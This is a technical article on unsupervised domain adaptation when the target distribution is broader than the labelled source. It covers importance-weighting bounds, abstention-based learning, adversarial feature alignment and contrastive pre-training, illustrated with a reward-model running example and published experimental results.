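When the source covers the whole target, the weighted error on the source equals the error on the target, E_S[w(x)·ℓ(f(x), y)] = L_T(f), so a developer can minimise target error without target labels. The developer uses the unlabelled target data only to estimate the weights.

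When the target is broad and its parts are disjoint, every labelled input has p_T(x) = s·p_S(x), so every weight p_T(x)/p_S(x) equals s. Weighting all the examples equally doesn't change which model fits best, so training gives the source-only baseline again. The weighted error also badly underestimates the target error. In the running example with s = 0.1, the weighted error is 0.2%, while the true error is 27.2%.

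In *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) proved that the weighted loss underestimates the true target loss for every classifier whenever the target's support extends beyond the source's, as long as the loss is always positive. They illustrate this with a grid of four squares, where the training data occupies the two on the left and the test data occupies all four. With one arrangement of labels, importance weighting works well because the boundary it learns on the left happens to continue correctly to the right. With another arrangement, it fails completely. Their method trains directly on labelled examples from the uncovered part. It solved both versions with one labelled example in each square, but it is not a UDA method because it needs target labels.

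Having very few labelled examples of a kind of input is not much better than having none. Suppose that long programs make up 0.1% of the labelled comparisons and 90% of the target. Reweighting the comparisons to match the target gives each long program a weight of 900. In a set of 10,000 comparisons, ten long programs then carry about 90% of the total weight, and a single wrong label among them can change the result. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) shows that target error is at most ε_S/C, where ε_S is the source error and the weight ratio C is the smallest value of p_S(x)/p_T(x), the source probability of an input divided by its target probability, over the target. In this example C is 1/900, so a source error of 0.1% is compatible with a target error of 90%. For a broad target C is zero, so there is no bound.

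Reweighting can also do harm when the source covers the target completely. In two further examples by Ben-David and colleagues, the source is spread over the whole interval from 0 to 1, and the target occupies a short stretch at one end. Reweighting cuts the target error from 100% to almost zero in one example and raises it by the same amount in the other. The second example flips the target labels, which breaks the covariate shift assumption, but the algorithm can't detect this because it receives the same data in both. Both examples have a target narrower than the source, so they show a risk of reweighting but not what happens on uncovered inputs.

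### A bound that counts only missing coverage

The Ben-David bound has a large D whenever the source and target have very different proportions, even if the source covers everything. Johansson and colleagues wanted a bound that penalises only a lack of coverage. They count an input as poorly covered if its source density is below a small threshold τ and its target density is at least as high as its source density. Their support sufficiency divergence is

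d_supp = P_T(x is poorly covered) − P_S(x is poorly covered).

For a loss between 0 and 1, their bound on the target error is

ε_T ≤ E_S[w_τ(x)·ℓ(f(x), y)] + d_supp + η.

The weight w_τ(x) is the usual p_T(x)/p_S(x) where the source density is at least τ, and 1 elsewhere. The term η is the extra target error from a model's features discarding information that matters more in the target than in the source. It is zero if the features keep all the information in the input. Otherwise, a developer can't observe it without target labels. The other two terms don't require target labels.

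The difference from the older bound is clearest when coverage is complete. Suppose 90% of the source comparisons are short and 10% are long, and the target has the opposite proportions. If the model is wrong on 1% of the short comparisons and 11% of the long ones, its source error is 2% and its target error is 10%. For a rich class of classifiers, D is 0.8, so the Ben-David bound is at least 82%. Both kinds of input are well covered, so d_supp is zero, and with η = 0 the support-based bound is exactly 10%.

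Johansson and colleagues also compare their divergence with the maximum mean discrepancy, a common measure of the distance between two distributions. The maximum mean discrepancy was larger in an example where the source fully covered the target than in one where much of the target was uncovered. Their divergence was correctly smaller in the covered example, at 0 compared with 0.33 in the other. The same reasoning led them to doubt methods that force source and target features to have identical distributions.

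For a broad target with no overlap between S and N, d_supp is 1 − s. With s = 0.1 and a source error of 2%, the bound is 90.2%, the same ceiling that splitting the error gave. However, this bound counts every uncovered input as a mistake.

### When unlabelled target data provably helps

In the impossibility proofs, the unlabelled target inputs are useless because they are the same under both labellings. In some other settings they provably help, mostly by showing which inputs are common in the target, but the source has to cover those inputs.

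Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, studied a case that ought to be easy. Covariate shift holds, and the developer knows a very small class of rules that contains a perfect one for the target. As Ben-David sets out the result, the source density is also at least half the target density at every input, and the class has a VC dimension of 1. (The VC dimension measures how flexible a class is, and with a dimension of 1 a few labels from the target itself would be enough.) Even so, for some such classes no algorithm can reach error ε with failure probability δ unless the numbers of labelled and unlabelled examples, m and n, satisfy

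m + n ≥ √((1 − 2(ε + δ))·|X|),

where |X| is the number of possible inputs. With ε = δ = 0.1 and a trillion possible inputs, the total is about 775,000 examples. Texts of twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,000 give 10⁸⁰ possible inputs, and the requirement rises to nearly 10⁴⁰. The difficulty is that the developer knows a good class for the target but not for the source, and has no target labels with which to choose from it.

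Ben-David and Urner also found settings in which a sample not much larger than this minimum is enough, and almost all of it can be unlabelled target examples. The learner then needs only as many labelled source examples as ordinary learning with that class would require. This proves that unlabelled target data can replace labels, which are usually far more expensive.

In an example from Ben-David, the final model has to be simple, such as a linear classifier, because it must be fast or easy to interpret. No linear classifier is right on every input, and several do equally well on the source but make mistakes on different inputs. The unlabelled data shows which of these inputs are common in the target, and without it no algorithm could choose correctly between the classifiers. The developer can give each target input the label of the most similar source example, then train the linear classifier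 on the target inputs with these labels.

These positive results all assume a weight ratio above zero, so they do not apply to the uncovered part of a broad target. For the reward model, they support a more modest use of the log, to find out which kinds of short answer matter most. Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) concluded in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* that even in ordinary semi-supervised learning, where there is no shift, unlabelled data can't reduce the number of labels that a guarantee requires unless one makes very strong assumptions.

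### Extrapolating a simple rule

Some guarantees apply to inputs that resemble no labelled example, but only under strict conditions on the rule. Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios*, proved one that suits a broad target unusually well. Importance weighting needs an upper bound on p_T(x)/p_S(x), but this ratio is unbounded for a broad target. Their theorem uses the inverse ratio, p_S(x)/p_T(x), which is at most 1/s because the target contains the source with weight s.

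The theorem requires both the model f and the true rule f\* to be polynomials of degree at most d. The target distribution must be log-concave, which means roughly that it has a single hump, as a normal distribution does. Substituting 1/s for the ratio gives

E_T[(f − f\*)²] ≤ C_d · (1/s)^(2d) · E_S[(f − f\*)²],

where C_d depends only on d. A small enough source error therefore guarantees a small target error, even where there are no labels at all. The cost rises steeply with the degree. With s = 0.1, the factor (1/s)^(2d) is 100 for a straight line and a million for a cubic. As a direct check, let the target be spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the source from 0 to 0.1. A straight-line fit can then have a mean squared error about 340 times as large on the target as on the source.

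Linear probing produces a score that is linear in the model's features, but the case d = 1 covers a reward model trained this way only if the correct score is also linear in those features. The features of the whole target must also form a single hump, but short replies, contracts and programs probably form separate clusters. The source must also vary, at least a little, in every direction in which the target varies. Kalavasis and colleagues show that if a yes-or-no feature has the same value in every labelled example, a model can be perfect on the source and wrong on every target input where the feature has its other value. "Contains computer code" would be such a feature for a reward model trained on short, simple answers.

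The guarantee does not extend to neural networks in general. Kalavasis and colleagues fitted a wave-like function of two variables on a small rectangle and tested the predictions on a much larger square around it. A degree-20 polynomial continued the pattern well over a significant part of the area with no data, but a six-layer neural network failed completely outside the rectangle. This small experiment used a network trained from scratch, so it is weak evidence about networks with extensive pre-training, but it shows that a good fit on the source data does not guarantee accurate predictions outside it.

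### Models that may decline to answer

Another way to obtain a guarantee is to let the model withhold an answer on some inputs. *Learning When to Stop*, a 2026 paper on imitation learning, argues that under arbitrary shift, any guarantee that holds for all distributions needs either this permission or structural assumptions.

Klivans and colleagues compare two forms of this idea. In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), the algorithm examines labelled source data and unlabelled target data, then either returns a classifier with target error of at most ε or rejects the whole target. It must accept if the source and target distributions are identical, but it may reject any other target, including every broader one. In PQ learning, named after the source and target distributions P and Q, the algorithm returns a classifier and a selector that accepts or rejects individual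 inputs. The selector may reject at most a fraction ε of source inputs, and at most a fraction ε of target inputs may be accepted and misclassified.

PQ learning suits a broad target better, because the model can answer on the covered part and pass the rest to a human rater. With s = 0.1 and ε = 1%, it rejects at most 0.9 + 0.1 × 1% = 90.1% of the target and answers on at least 9.9%. But the limit on mistakes is 1% of the whole target, so if the model answers on only 9.9%, about a tenth of its answers could be wrong. Making that proportion small requires a much smaller ε. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) explains that the definition limits rejections on the source and not on the target because the two distributions may be very different, which makes a low rejection rate on the target impossible in general.

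Klivans and colleagues' main result is that the two forms are equally hard when nothing is known about the source distribution. They can convert any efficient algorithm that accepts or rejects whole targets into a selector that judges individual inputs. Each rejection by the original algorithm gives a little information about how source and target inputs differ, which they use to divide the inputs into smaller regions. In each final region, either the original algorithm accepts, almost all inputs come from the target, or target inputs are rare. The selector rejects the regions that contain almost only target inputs, so for a broad target it rejects most of N.

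The equivalence also shows that, even for halfspaces, both tasks are at least as computationally hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory. Efficient algorithms exist when the source distribution is well behaved. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives one for networks with a single hidden layer, which are much simpler than the networks developers fine-tune. These methods can only identify inputs on which a model's answers have no guarantee. They do not make the model more accurate on uncovered inputs.

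### Assumptions that can fill the gap

To do better than abstaining, a method needs some link between N and the labelled data. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) considers the extreme case of a single unlabelled target input outside the source's support, and calls the problem ill-posed unless one assumes a relationship between source and target. Four kinds of link underlie most practical methods.

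The simplest assumption is smoothness, which means that similar inputs usually have the same label. Ben-David describes a guarantee based on smoothness for the nearest-neighbour method, which gives each target input the label of the closest source example. The guarantee requires source examples near every target input, though not at the same point, so it extends coverage only a short distance. It also requires many more labels as the number of dimensions d grows. The part of the bound that depends on the number of labels m shrinks as m^(−1/(d+1)), so with ten dimensions, halving it takes 2,048 times as many labels. Johansson and colleagues show that if a model's error varies smoothly from input to input, they no longer have to count every uncovered input as a mistake in their bound.

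Labels can be inferred for inputs further from the labelled examples under a cluster assumption, which is that the boundaries between classes run through regions with few inputs. If this holds, a dense group of inputs probably shares one label, so one labelled member can be enough to label the whole group. Unlabelled target data helps because it shows where the groups are. But a group that lies entirely within N has no labelled member from which to infer its label.

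Augmentations can connect labelled inputs to unlabelled inputs that do not resemble them. An augmentation is a small change that should not affect the label, such as cropping a photograph or rewording a sentence. If a chain of these changes leads from labelled inputs to unlabelled ones, a method can carry the labels along it. Gradual change is similar, but the intermediate steps are real inputs. For example, a log of requests might contain answers of every length between two sentences and twenty pages, so a model could adapt to slightly longer answers at each step.

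The unlabelled data can show whether such groups, chains or intermediate steps exist, but not whether the correct label stays the same along them. If raters reward brevity in a two-sentence reply and thoroughness in a contract, the preference reverses somewhere in between, and a method that extends labels from the replies to the contracts will assign them wrong labels with high confidence.

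## Does it help to make source and target features alike?

In feature alignment, the developer trains a network to produce domain-invariant features, which have the same distribution for source and target inputs. The developer hopes that a head fitted to the labelled source data will then also work on target inputs which that data doesn't cover. This can succeed when source and target differ only in ways that don't affect the label, such as the colour behind a handwritten digit, but a broad target usually differs in ways that do affect it.

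### How domain-adversarial training works

The Ben-David bound limits the target error in terms of the source error, the divergence D and the joint error λ. A developer can't change the inputs but can change the features that the network computes from them, and D may be much smaller between the source and target features than between the source and target inputs. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) turned this idea into a training method, DANN, in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*.

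The network has three parts. A shared encoder e turns each input x into features z = e(x), a label head h predicts the label from z, and a domain classifier c estimates the probability that z came from a target input. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled source inputs and a batch of unlabelled target inputs, and compute features for both.
2. Measure the label loss on the source batch and the domain loss on both batches.
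3. Adjust the head to lower the label loss, and the domain classifier to lower the domain loss.
4. Adjust the encoder to lower the label loss and raise the domain loss.

In symbols, the training looks for

min over e and h, max over c, of L_label(e, h) − γ·L_domain(e, c),

where L_domain = −E_S[log(1 − c(e(x)))] − E_T[log c(e(x))].

L_label is the usual loss on the source labels, and γ is the weight on alignment. Ganin and colleagues make all the updates in one pass by placing a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain classifier. The layer leaves the features unchanged during the forward computation and flips the sign of the gradient during backpropagation.

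When the two feature distributions are identical, no domain classifier can do better than chance. With a broad target and equal batches, the best possible domain classifier labels everything in N as target and errs only on the covered share of the target, which it labels as source. Its error starts at s/2, or 5% when s = 0.1, and training changes the encoder to push that error towards 50%.

In a small demonstration by Ganin and colleagues, the source data formed two interlocking crescents, one for each class, and the target data formed the same pattern rotated by 35°. An ordinary network misclassified some of the target points, while DANN classified every point in both sets correctly.

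### Other distances between features

Some methods replace the domain classifier with a direct measure of distance. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares averages:

MMD² = ‖ mean of φ(z) over the source − mean of φ(z) over the target ‖².

The function φ maps features into a much larger space, so the averages reflect the whole shape of each distribution. With the usual Gaussian kernel, the formula is the average similarity between pairs of source features, plus the average similarity between pairs of target features, minus twice the average similarity between source and target features. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It shrinks as two clouds of points approach each other, even before they overlap.

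All these measures reach their minimum when the distributions are identical, but that alone does not make the head correct on the target. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, give two conditions that together make the best head for the source also the best head for the target. The source and target have the same feature distribution, and any given features have the same label probabilities in both. Unlabelled data can confirm the first condition but not the second. Covariate shift doesn't guarantee the second either, because an encoder can give the same features to a source input labelled 1 and a target input labelled 0.

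### What exact matching requires of a broad target

The features of a broad target are a mixture, just as its inputs are:

P_T(z) = s·P_S(z) + (1 − s)·P_N(z).

If the target features have exactly the same distribution as the source features, then P_T = P_S, and the equation reduces to P_N(z) = P_S(z). The features of the uncovered inputs alone must therefore follow the source distribution, however large the covered share is. In the running example, the features of contracts, programs and proofs, taken together, would need the same distribution as those of short answers.

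The features then can't contain anything that would separate the two groups, such as length or difficulty, even if the right judgement depends on it. A reward model could not, for example, favour brevity in short replies and thoroughness in contracts. Exact matching also forces the scores themselves to have the same distribution on both sides, because the head computes them from the features. If the logged responses are worse on average than the labelled ones, the average score can't reflect this. (Wu and Choudhury's DIAL aligns features in reward models.)

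### When the label proportions differ

Label proportions show the cost most clearly. Suppose a developer trains a classifier to flag harmful requests, with 50% harmful examples in the labelled set, while only 10% of the requests in the broad target are harmful. With identical feature distributions, the head flags the same fraction p of both. Its source error is at least |p − 0.5| and its target error at least |p − 0.1|, so

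ε_S + ε_T ≥ |p − 0.5| + |p − 0.1| ≥ 0.4.

A head that makes no errors on the source flags half of all target requests, and the harmless requests it flags make up at least 40% of the target. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* proves more generally that when the source error is zero, the target error is at least the difference between the source and target label proportions.

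*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* gives a lower bound that also covers imperfect matching. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance d_JS, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the labels differ at least as much as the features do, then

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½·[d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features)]².

Here d_JS(labels) compares the label proportions in source and target, and d_JS(features) compares the feature distributions. Moving the features closer together raises the bound, which also applies with separate encoders for source and target. For proportions of 50% and 10%, d_JS(labels) is about 0.38, so if the features match exactly, the bound is about 0.07, much weaker than the 0.4 from the direct argument.

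The direct argument extends to imperfect matching. If V is the largest difference between the probabilities that the source and target feature distributions give to any set, the fractions of source and target examples that a classifier flags can differ by at most V, and its error rates on the two sum to at least 0.4 − V. A classifier that makes no errors on source or target therefore needs features for which V is at least 0.4.

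Experiments agree with the theory. In an artificial problem from the relaxed-alignment paper, 50% of source labels and 90% of target labels are positive, so exact matching limits a model that is perfect on the source to 60% accuracy on the target. Training on the source alone gave 89.4% target accuracy, and DANN gave 59.1%. In a test on handwritten digits, with the MNIST collection as the source and the USPS collection as the target, DANN raised accuracy from 66.7% to 78.5% when the target had all ten digits, but lowered it from 74.3% to 50.0% when the target had only the digits 0 to 4.

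Johansson and colleagues removed digits from the target one class at a time and found that DANN became steadily worse. But a new head trained on target labels, with DANN's features left fixed, did almost as well as a network trained entirely on target labels. The features had kept the necessary information, but the head trained on source labels did not use it correctly. These targets are narrower than their sources, but the argument from label proportions also applies to broader targets.

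Longer training may also lower target accuracy. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* reports that, in four transfers between digit datasets with different label proportions, DANN's target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while its source accuracy kept rising.

### Two features that match equally well

Preference pairs largely avoid the problem of label proportions, but balanced labels don't guarantee that alignment will help. In the example from Johansson and colleagues, two features have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. The example also shows that perfect alignment can be worthless.

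Suppose each input is a point (x₁, x₂) with both coordinates between −1 and 1. The correct label is 1 when x₂ is positive. Source points are spread evenly over the two quadrants where x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs, and uncovered points over the two where they have the same sign. The encoder can keep only one coordinate.

x₁ and x₂ are each spread evenly from −1 to 1 in both groups, so either coordinate alone is a perfectly domain-invariant feature. Either can also fit the source perfectly, because x₁ and x₂ always have opposite signs there. On the uncovered points they have the same sign, so the rule based on x₁ is wrong on every one of them.

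| Coordinate kept | Rule that fits the source | Feature distance | Source error | Error on uncovered points | Error on a broad target with s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | 1 if positive | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| x₁ | 1 if negative | 0 | 0% | 100% | 90% |

The last column mixes source points into the target. Both coordinates are still evenly spread, so the alignment remains perfect and the training loss is still the same for the good encoder and the bad one. An encoder that kept both coordinates would preserve the information needed for the right rule, but a domain classifier could then separate source from target by checking whether the signs agree, so DANN would penalise that encoder.

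### Relaxing the match

Exact matching asks for more than the transfer of labels requires. If the head makes no mistakes on the source, it is enough for every target feature to fall where there are source features with the same label. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* therefore replaces equality with a limit on the density ratio:

p_T(z)/p_S(z) ≤ 1 + β for every z.

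Some source features may now have few target features near them, or none. If features have the same labels in source and target, the target error is at most (1 + β)·ε_S. For the classifier of harmful requests, harmless requests make up 50% of the source and 90% of the target, so β must be at least 0.9/0.5 − 1 = 0.8 for a perfect classifier to be possible. One version of the method ranks the examples in each source batch by how target-like the domain classifier rates them, and aligns the target with only the top 1/(1 + β) of them.

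On the artificial problem where DANN reached 59.1%, all five relaxed versions scored at least 99.5% with β = 4. Results on the digits were less consistent. When the USPS target had only the digits 5 to 9, six relaxed versions scored between 48.7% and 67.5%, compared with 59.5% for source-only training and 28.2% for DANN.

However, this relaxation doesn't suit a broad target, because it allows for source inputs with no counterpart in the target, not the reverse. The encoder must still give every contract and program features that match those of some short answer, though β gives it more freedom over the proportions. Limiting the opposite ratio, p_S(z)/p_T(z), wouldn't help either. The target contains the source with weight s, so this ratio is at most 1/s for any encoder, and a limit of 1/s would have no effect on training.

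The method's guarantee assumes that the target consists of connected groups of inputs, each with a single label and each overlapping the source. For example, if the source has small and medium-sized cats and dogs and the target has medium-sized and large ones, the medium-sized animals connect the target to the source. An encoder that changes smoothly can't split a connected group between two well-separated regions of feature space, so the large cats stay with the medium-sized ones. If the assumption holds only partly, the error bound includes δ, the share of the target with no such connection to the source. If long programs and contracts form groups of their own, δ is about 1 − s, and with s = 0.1 the bound is at least 90%.

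### Setting unfamiliar inputs aside

Open-set methods reject some target inputs instead of aligning them all. Saito, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, add an "unknown" output to a classifier that has one output for each known class. Let u be the probability that it gives to "unknown" for a target input. The adversarial loss is

L = −½·log u − ½·log(1 − u).

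The classifier learns to minimise this loss, which pulls u towards ½, and the encoder learns to maximise it, which pushes u towards 0 or 1. The features of target inputs that resemble a known class therefore tend to move towards the source features, and those of other target inputs tend to move away. The method needs no labelled examples of unknown classes, but Saito and colleagues found that it also rejected many target images from known classes.

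*Universal Domain Adaptation Benchmark for Time Series Data Representation* (2025) divides universal adaptation into two tasks: aligning the shared classes and detecting unknown target inputs. As *Tackling Dimensional Collapse toward Comprehensive Universal Domain Adaptation* (2024) describes it, the model assigns each target input either to a shared class or to a single extra class for everything new, so it can't tell one new class from another.

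At best, then, such a method would align the tenth of the reward model's target that the labelled data covers, where the error is already 2%, and reject the rest, including every contract. The developer could send the rejected comparisons to human raters, as with the selector in PQ learning, but would not have PQ learning's guarantee.

A method that rejects inputs from unknown classes can also reject the wrong ones, because it judges inputs only by their resemblance to the labelled data. A painting of a dog and a photograph of a wolf may both look unlike the labelled photographs of dogs, but the painting should be aligned with them and the wolf rejected. *Universal Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation by Mitigating Common-Class Bias* (2024) describes the opposite mistake, in which a model maps classes found only in the target data to familiar ones, and training on its own pseudo-labels reinforces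 the error. The idea of an unknown class hardly applies to a reward model, since its possible labels never change.

### Results with large pre-trained encoders

Most alignment methods date from a time when pre-trained encoders were much weaker. *Universal Domain Adaptation from Foundation Models* (Deng and Jia, 2023) repeated the comparison with three encoders and four image collections. It measured the H-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on known classes and accuracy at detecting unknown ones. With ResNet50, an older encoder, the source-only baseline averaged 47.6 and the best of three adaptation methods averaged 66.4. With DINOv2, a newer encoder trained without labels and kept frozen, the baseline averaged 74.6 and the best method 75.8. DINOv2 without adaptation therefore scored higher than ResNet50 with it. The gap between the baseline and the best method was larger with CLIP, at 77.0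 against 83.1.

Some of their tests used broader targets, which contained every source class plus new ones. The models only had to flag the new classes, not name them. With frozen DINOv2, the source-only baseline averaged 77.2 on these tests across the four collections, and the three adaptation methods averaged 71.2, 78.2 and 81.1. So adaptation can still help with a good encoder, depending on the method.

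In *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* (July 2026), Tran, Lahni and colleagues compared alignment methods for text on frozen language encoders. They trained a small network on top of each encoder with about 72,000 labelled shop and restaurant reviews, then tested whether it could tell positive from negative in film reviews and financial news. The encoders included FinBERT, which has extra pre-training on financial text, and three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding. They scored performance by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the positive and negative classes equal weight.

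On film reviews, no combination of methods raised any encoder's score by more than 0.003, and some lowered it by up to 0.028. The financial results varied far more:

| Training | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | FinBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 0.309 | 0.632 | 0.421 | 0.902 |
| DANN | 0.389 | 0.708 | 0.428 | 0.796 |
| MMD | 0.442 | 0.728 | 0.331 | 0.923 |
| DANN and MMD | 0.637 | 0.665 | 0.412 | 0.891 |
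| Contrastive loss | 0.549 | 0.613 | 0.399 | 0.978 |

Tran and colleagues suggest that alignment helps when an encoder captures little about the target, and that DANN harms an encoder that already captures it well, because the features that mark a text as financial are also useful for judging it. This fits the theory, but the evidence is weak. The financial test set had only 93 examples, and the alignment methods also trained on them without their labels. Most figures come from a single run, and across the three runs of the 8B encoder, the standard deviation reached 0.118.

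The largest gain also starts from a failed baseline, the smallest encoder's score of 0.309. About 61% of the financial examples are positive, so labelling them all positive would score 0.38. The contrastive loss, which draws together source examples with the same label and uses no target data, raised that encoder's score by more than DANN or MMD did alone. Some of the apparent benefit of alignment may therefore come from repairing poor source training. In a separate run that adapted first to film reviews and then to financial news with all three losses, the 8B encoder scored 0.944, more than twice its result in any row of the table. Financial news is also a different target from the reviews rather than a broader one.

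*C-DGPA* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much adversarial alignment contributes to a method that keeps CLIP frozen and learns prompts, which are short vectors fed to the encoder with each input. On Office-Home, a collection of images of everyday objects in four visual styles, CLIP scored 82.1% without any training and 86.5% with the full method. Removing the adversarial part lowered the score only to 86.2%, while removing the other part, which uses pseudo-labels to align the features class by class, lowered it to 85.7%. The best weight on the adversarial loss was 0.01, the smallest tried, and a weight of 2 reduced accuracy to 85.7%.

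Jiao and colleagues train an encoder on source and target images together, using adversarial alignment and a contrastive loss that needs no labels. They then freeze the encoder and fit a head to the source labels. They tried training the encoder from scratch and from pre-trained weights, and report particularly strong results from scratch, where the method beat a plain vision transformer on five of six Office-Home transfers.

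## Can pre-training on the broad data carry labels outward?

Feature alignment trains an encoder to produce similar features for source and target inputs. An alternative is to pre-train the encoder on unlabelled source and target inputs together, without forcing their features to match, and then fine-tune on the source labels. This can carry labels to target inputs that look nothing like the labelled ones, but only if a chain of similar inputs links the two.

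### How contrastive pre-training works

In contrastive pre-training, the developer makes two augmented copies of each unlabelled image and trains the encoder to give them similar features, while giving unrelated images different ones. The augmentations can be drastic. A crop may keep only 8% of the picture, and other changes blur it or remove its colours. Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Connect, Not Collapse*, pre-train an encoder this way on a pool of source and target images, then fine-tune it on the source labels. Their theory uses the loss

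L(φ) = −2·E[φ(x)·φ(x⁺)] + E[(φ(x)·φ(x′))²],

where φ(x) is the list of features for x, x and x⁺ are copies of the same image, and x and x′ are two images drawn independently. The first term falls as the features of matching copies line up, and the second rises when unrelated images have overlapping features.

This loss does not refer to domains or classes. Labels can spread because drastic augmentations make different kinds of image harder to tell apart. For example, a small, colourless crop of a clock photo can look like a crop of a clock sketch, so the encoder must give the photo and the sketch somewhat similar features.

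### A worked example with four kinds of image

Shen and colleagues illustrate the theory with sketches and photos of clocks and butterflies. The sketches have labels and the photos are the target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an augmented copy of an image looks like the same object in the same style 76% of the time. It looks like the same object in the other style 13% of the time, the other object in the same style 10% of the time, and the other object in the other style 1% of the time.

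The edge weight between two kinds of image is the probability that two copies of one original look like those two kinds. The numbers above give these weights:

- w₀ = 0.15 for the same kind of image
- w_d = 0.05 across domains (a clock sketch and a clock photo)
- w_c = 0.04 across classes (a clock sketch and a butterfly sketch)
- w_b = 0.01 across both (a clock sketch and a butterfly photo)

The best encoder depends only on the 4 × 4 matrix of these weights. The eigenvectors of the matrix are four patterns of plus and minus signs, and the eigenvalues show how much each pattern contributes to it:

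| Pattern | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | w₀ + w_d + w_c + w_b = 0.25 |
| Class | + | − | + | − | w₀ + w_d − w_c − w_b = 0.15 |
| Domain | + | + | − | − | w₀ − w_d + w_c − w_b = 0.13 |
| Interaction | + | − | − | + | w₀ − w_d − w_c + w_b = 0.07 |

An encoder with three features keeps the three patterns with the largest eigenvalues and drops the interaction. Each feature's size is twice the square root of its eigenvalue, so a clock photo gets 1 for the constant, 0.77 for class and −0.72 for domain. The two labelled sketches differ only in the class feature, so a head with a small penalty on large weights uses only that feature and classifies both photos correctly. The domain feature still separates sketches from photos perfectly, which DANN tries to prevent.

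The class pattern outranks the interaction only if w_d is larger than w_b. If those two weights swap values, the class eigenvalue falls to 0.07 and the interaction's rises to 0.15. The encoder then drops the class pattern, and the head learns to use the interaction and misclassifies both photos.

Shen and colleagues also require w_c to be larger than w_b, which ranks the domain pattern above the interaction, but this condition matters less. An encoder with four features keeps every pattern, and a lightly penalised head then gives the clock photo about (w_d − w_b)/(w₀ − w_c) = 0.04/0.11, or 36%, of the clock sketch's score. The photo's score is smaller but has the right sign whenever w_d is larger than w_b. Shen and colleagues cite later work by HaoChen and others that proves transfer in a more general setting without the condition on w_c.

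A general version of the theorem covers any number of classes and domains, with labels in only one domain. Its bound on target error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of images of each class in each domain. The theorem therefore allows for the many domains that a broad target often contains, but it assumes that all of them are linked equally strongly to the labelled one. A developer also can't check the main condition, because telling w_d from w_b requires knowing the classes of the target images.

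### Target images with no link to the source

Now suppose the target also contains X-rays of clocks and butterflies, and no augmented X-ray looks like a sketch or a photo, so the edge weights between the X-rays and the other images are all zero. Pre-training can still produce a feature that separates clock X-rays from butterfly X-rays, because the X-rays are linked to each other, but this feature is zero for every sketch. The head trained on the labelled sketches therefore gives it zero weight, and every X-ray gets a score of exactly zero. Swapping the true labels of the X-rays would change neither the features nor the head, just as in the impossibility proofs.

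However, the link to the source can be indirect. In another example from Shen and colleagues, eight images form a ring of four pairs, each with one image from each class. Only one pair is labelled, and the other six images are the target. Augmentations connect neighbouring pairs but never turn a labelled image into one from the opposite pair. Source-only training and DANN can therefore both misclassify the opposite pair, an error of one third on the target, even with the same augmentations as contrastive pre-training. Contrastive pre-training classifies all six target images correctly if the weight between neighbours of the same class is larger than the sum of the two weights between classes. If the labelled pair also counts as part of the target, this is a small broad target with s = 0.25.

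In the reward model's log of requests, formal proofs might have no such chain to anything the raters judged. Pre-training on the log would still produce useful features for proofs, but the head would not learn how to use them from the labels on short answers.

### Evidence that connections matter

Shen and colleagues tested the method on DomainNet (40 kinds of object in photos, sketches, paintings and clip art) and on two collections, Living-17 and Entity-30, whose source and target contain different varieties of the same classes, such as different species of ape. All the models in this table trained from scratch with the same strong augmentations:

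| Training | DomainNet | Living-17 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 37.7% | 63.3% | 52.5% |
| DANN | 45.8% | 71.3% | 57.5% |
| Contrastive pre-training on source and target | 44.9% | 75.1% | 62.0% |
| Contrastive pre-training on further domains too | 51.7% | 82.0% | 65.9% |

The comparison slightly favours DANN, because Shen and colleagues chose its settings by target accuracy but chose those for contrastive pre-training once, without labels. The models in the first row had no pre-training, so contrastive pre-training on the source images alone is a fairer source-only baseline. It reached 62.7% on Living-17 and 52.3% on Entity-30. Adding the target images raised accuracy by about 12 and 10 points, respectively.

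The setup in the last row is the closest to a broad unlabelled pool. Pre-training on extra domains helped some transfers far more than others. Accuracy on the clip-art-to-paintings transfer rose from 25.1% to 41.7%, but accuracy on photos-to-sketches rose only from 43.8% to 44.6%. The extra images may have linked clip art to paintings, though Shen and colleagues did not test this. Each target was still a separate domain that did not contain the source.

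They estimated the connectivity between two groups of augmented images by training a classifier to tell the groups apart and measuring its error rate. On DomainNet, a classifier told two domains apart with 8% error using the contrastive features, compared with 14% using DANN's. The contrastive features so kept the domains more distinct, yet they transferred about as well as DANN's. The directions that separated classes were also almost perpendicular to those that separated domains, as in the four-image example.

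The ratios w_d/w_b and w_c/w_b accounted for much of the variation in target accuracy across the 12 DomainNet transfers (R² = 0.78, where 1 is a perfect fit). The fitted formula depends far more on the first ratio (exponent 14.9) than on the second (exponent 2.7). Because two exponents were fitted to only 12 data points, the R² probably overstates how well the ratios would predict new cases. The same formula fitted DANN and another adaptation method much less well, with an average R² of 0.21.

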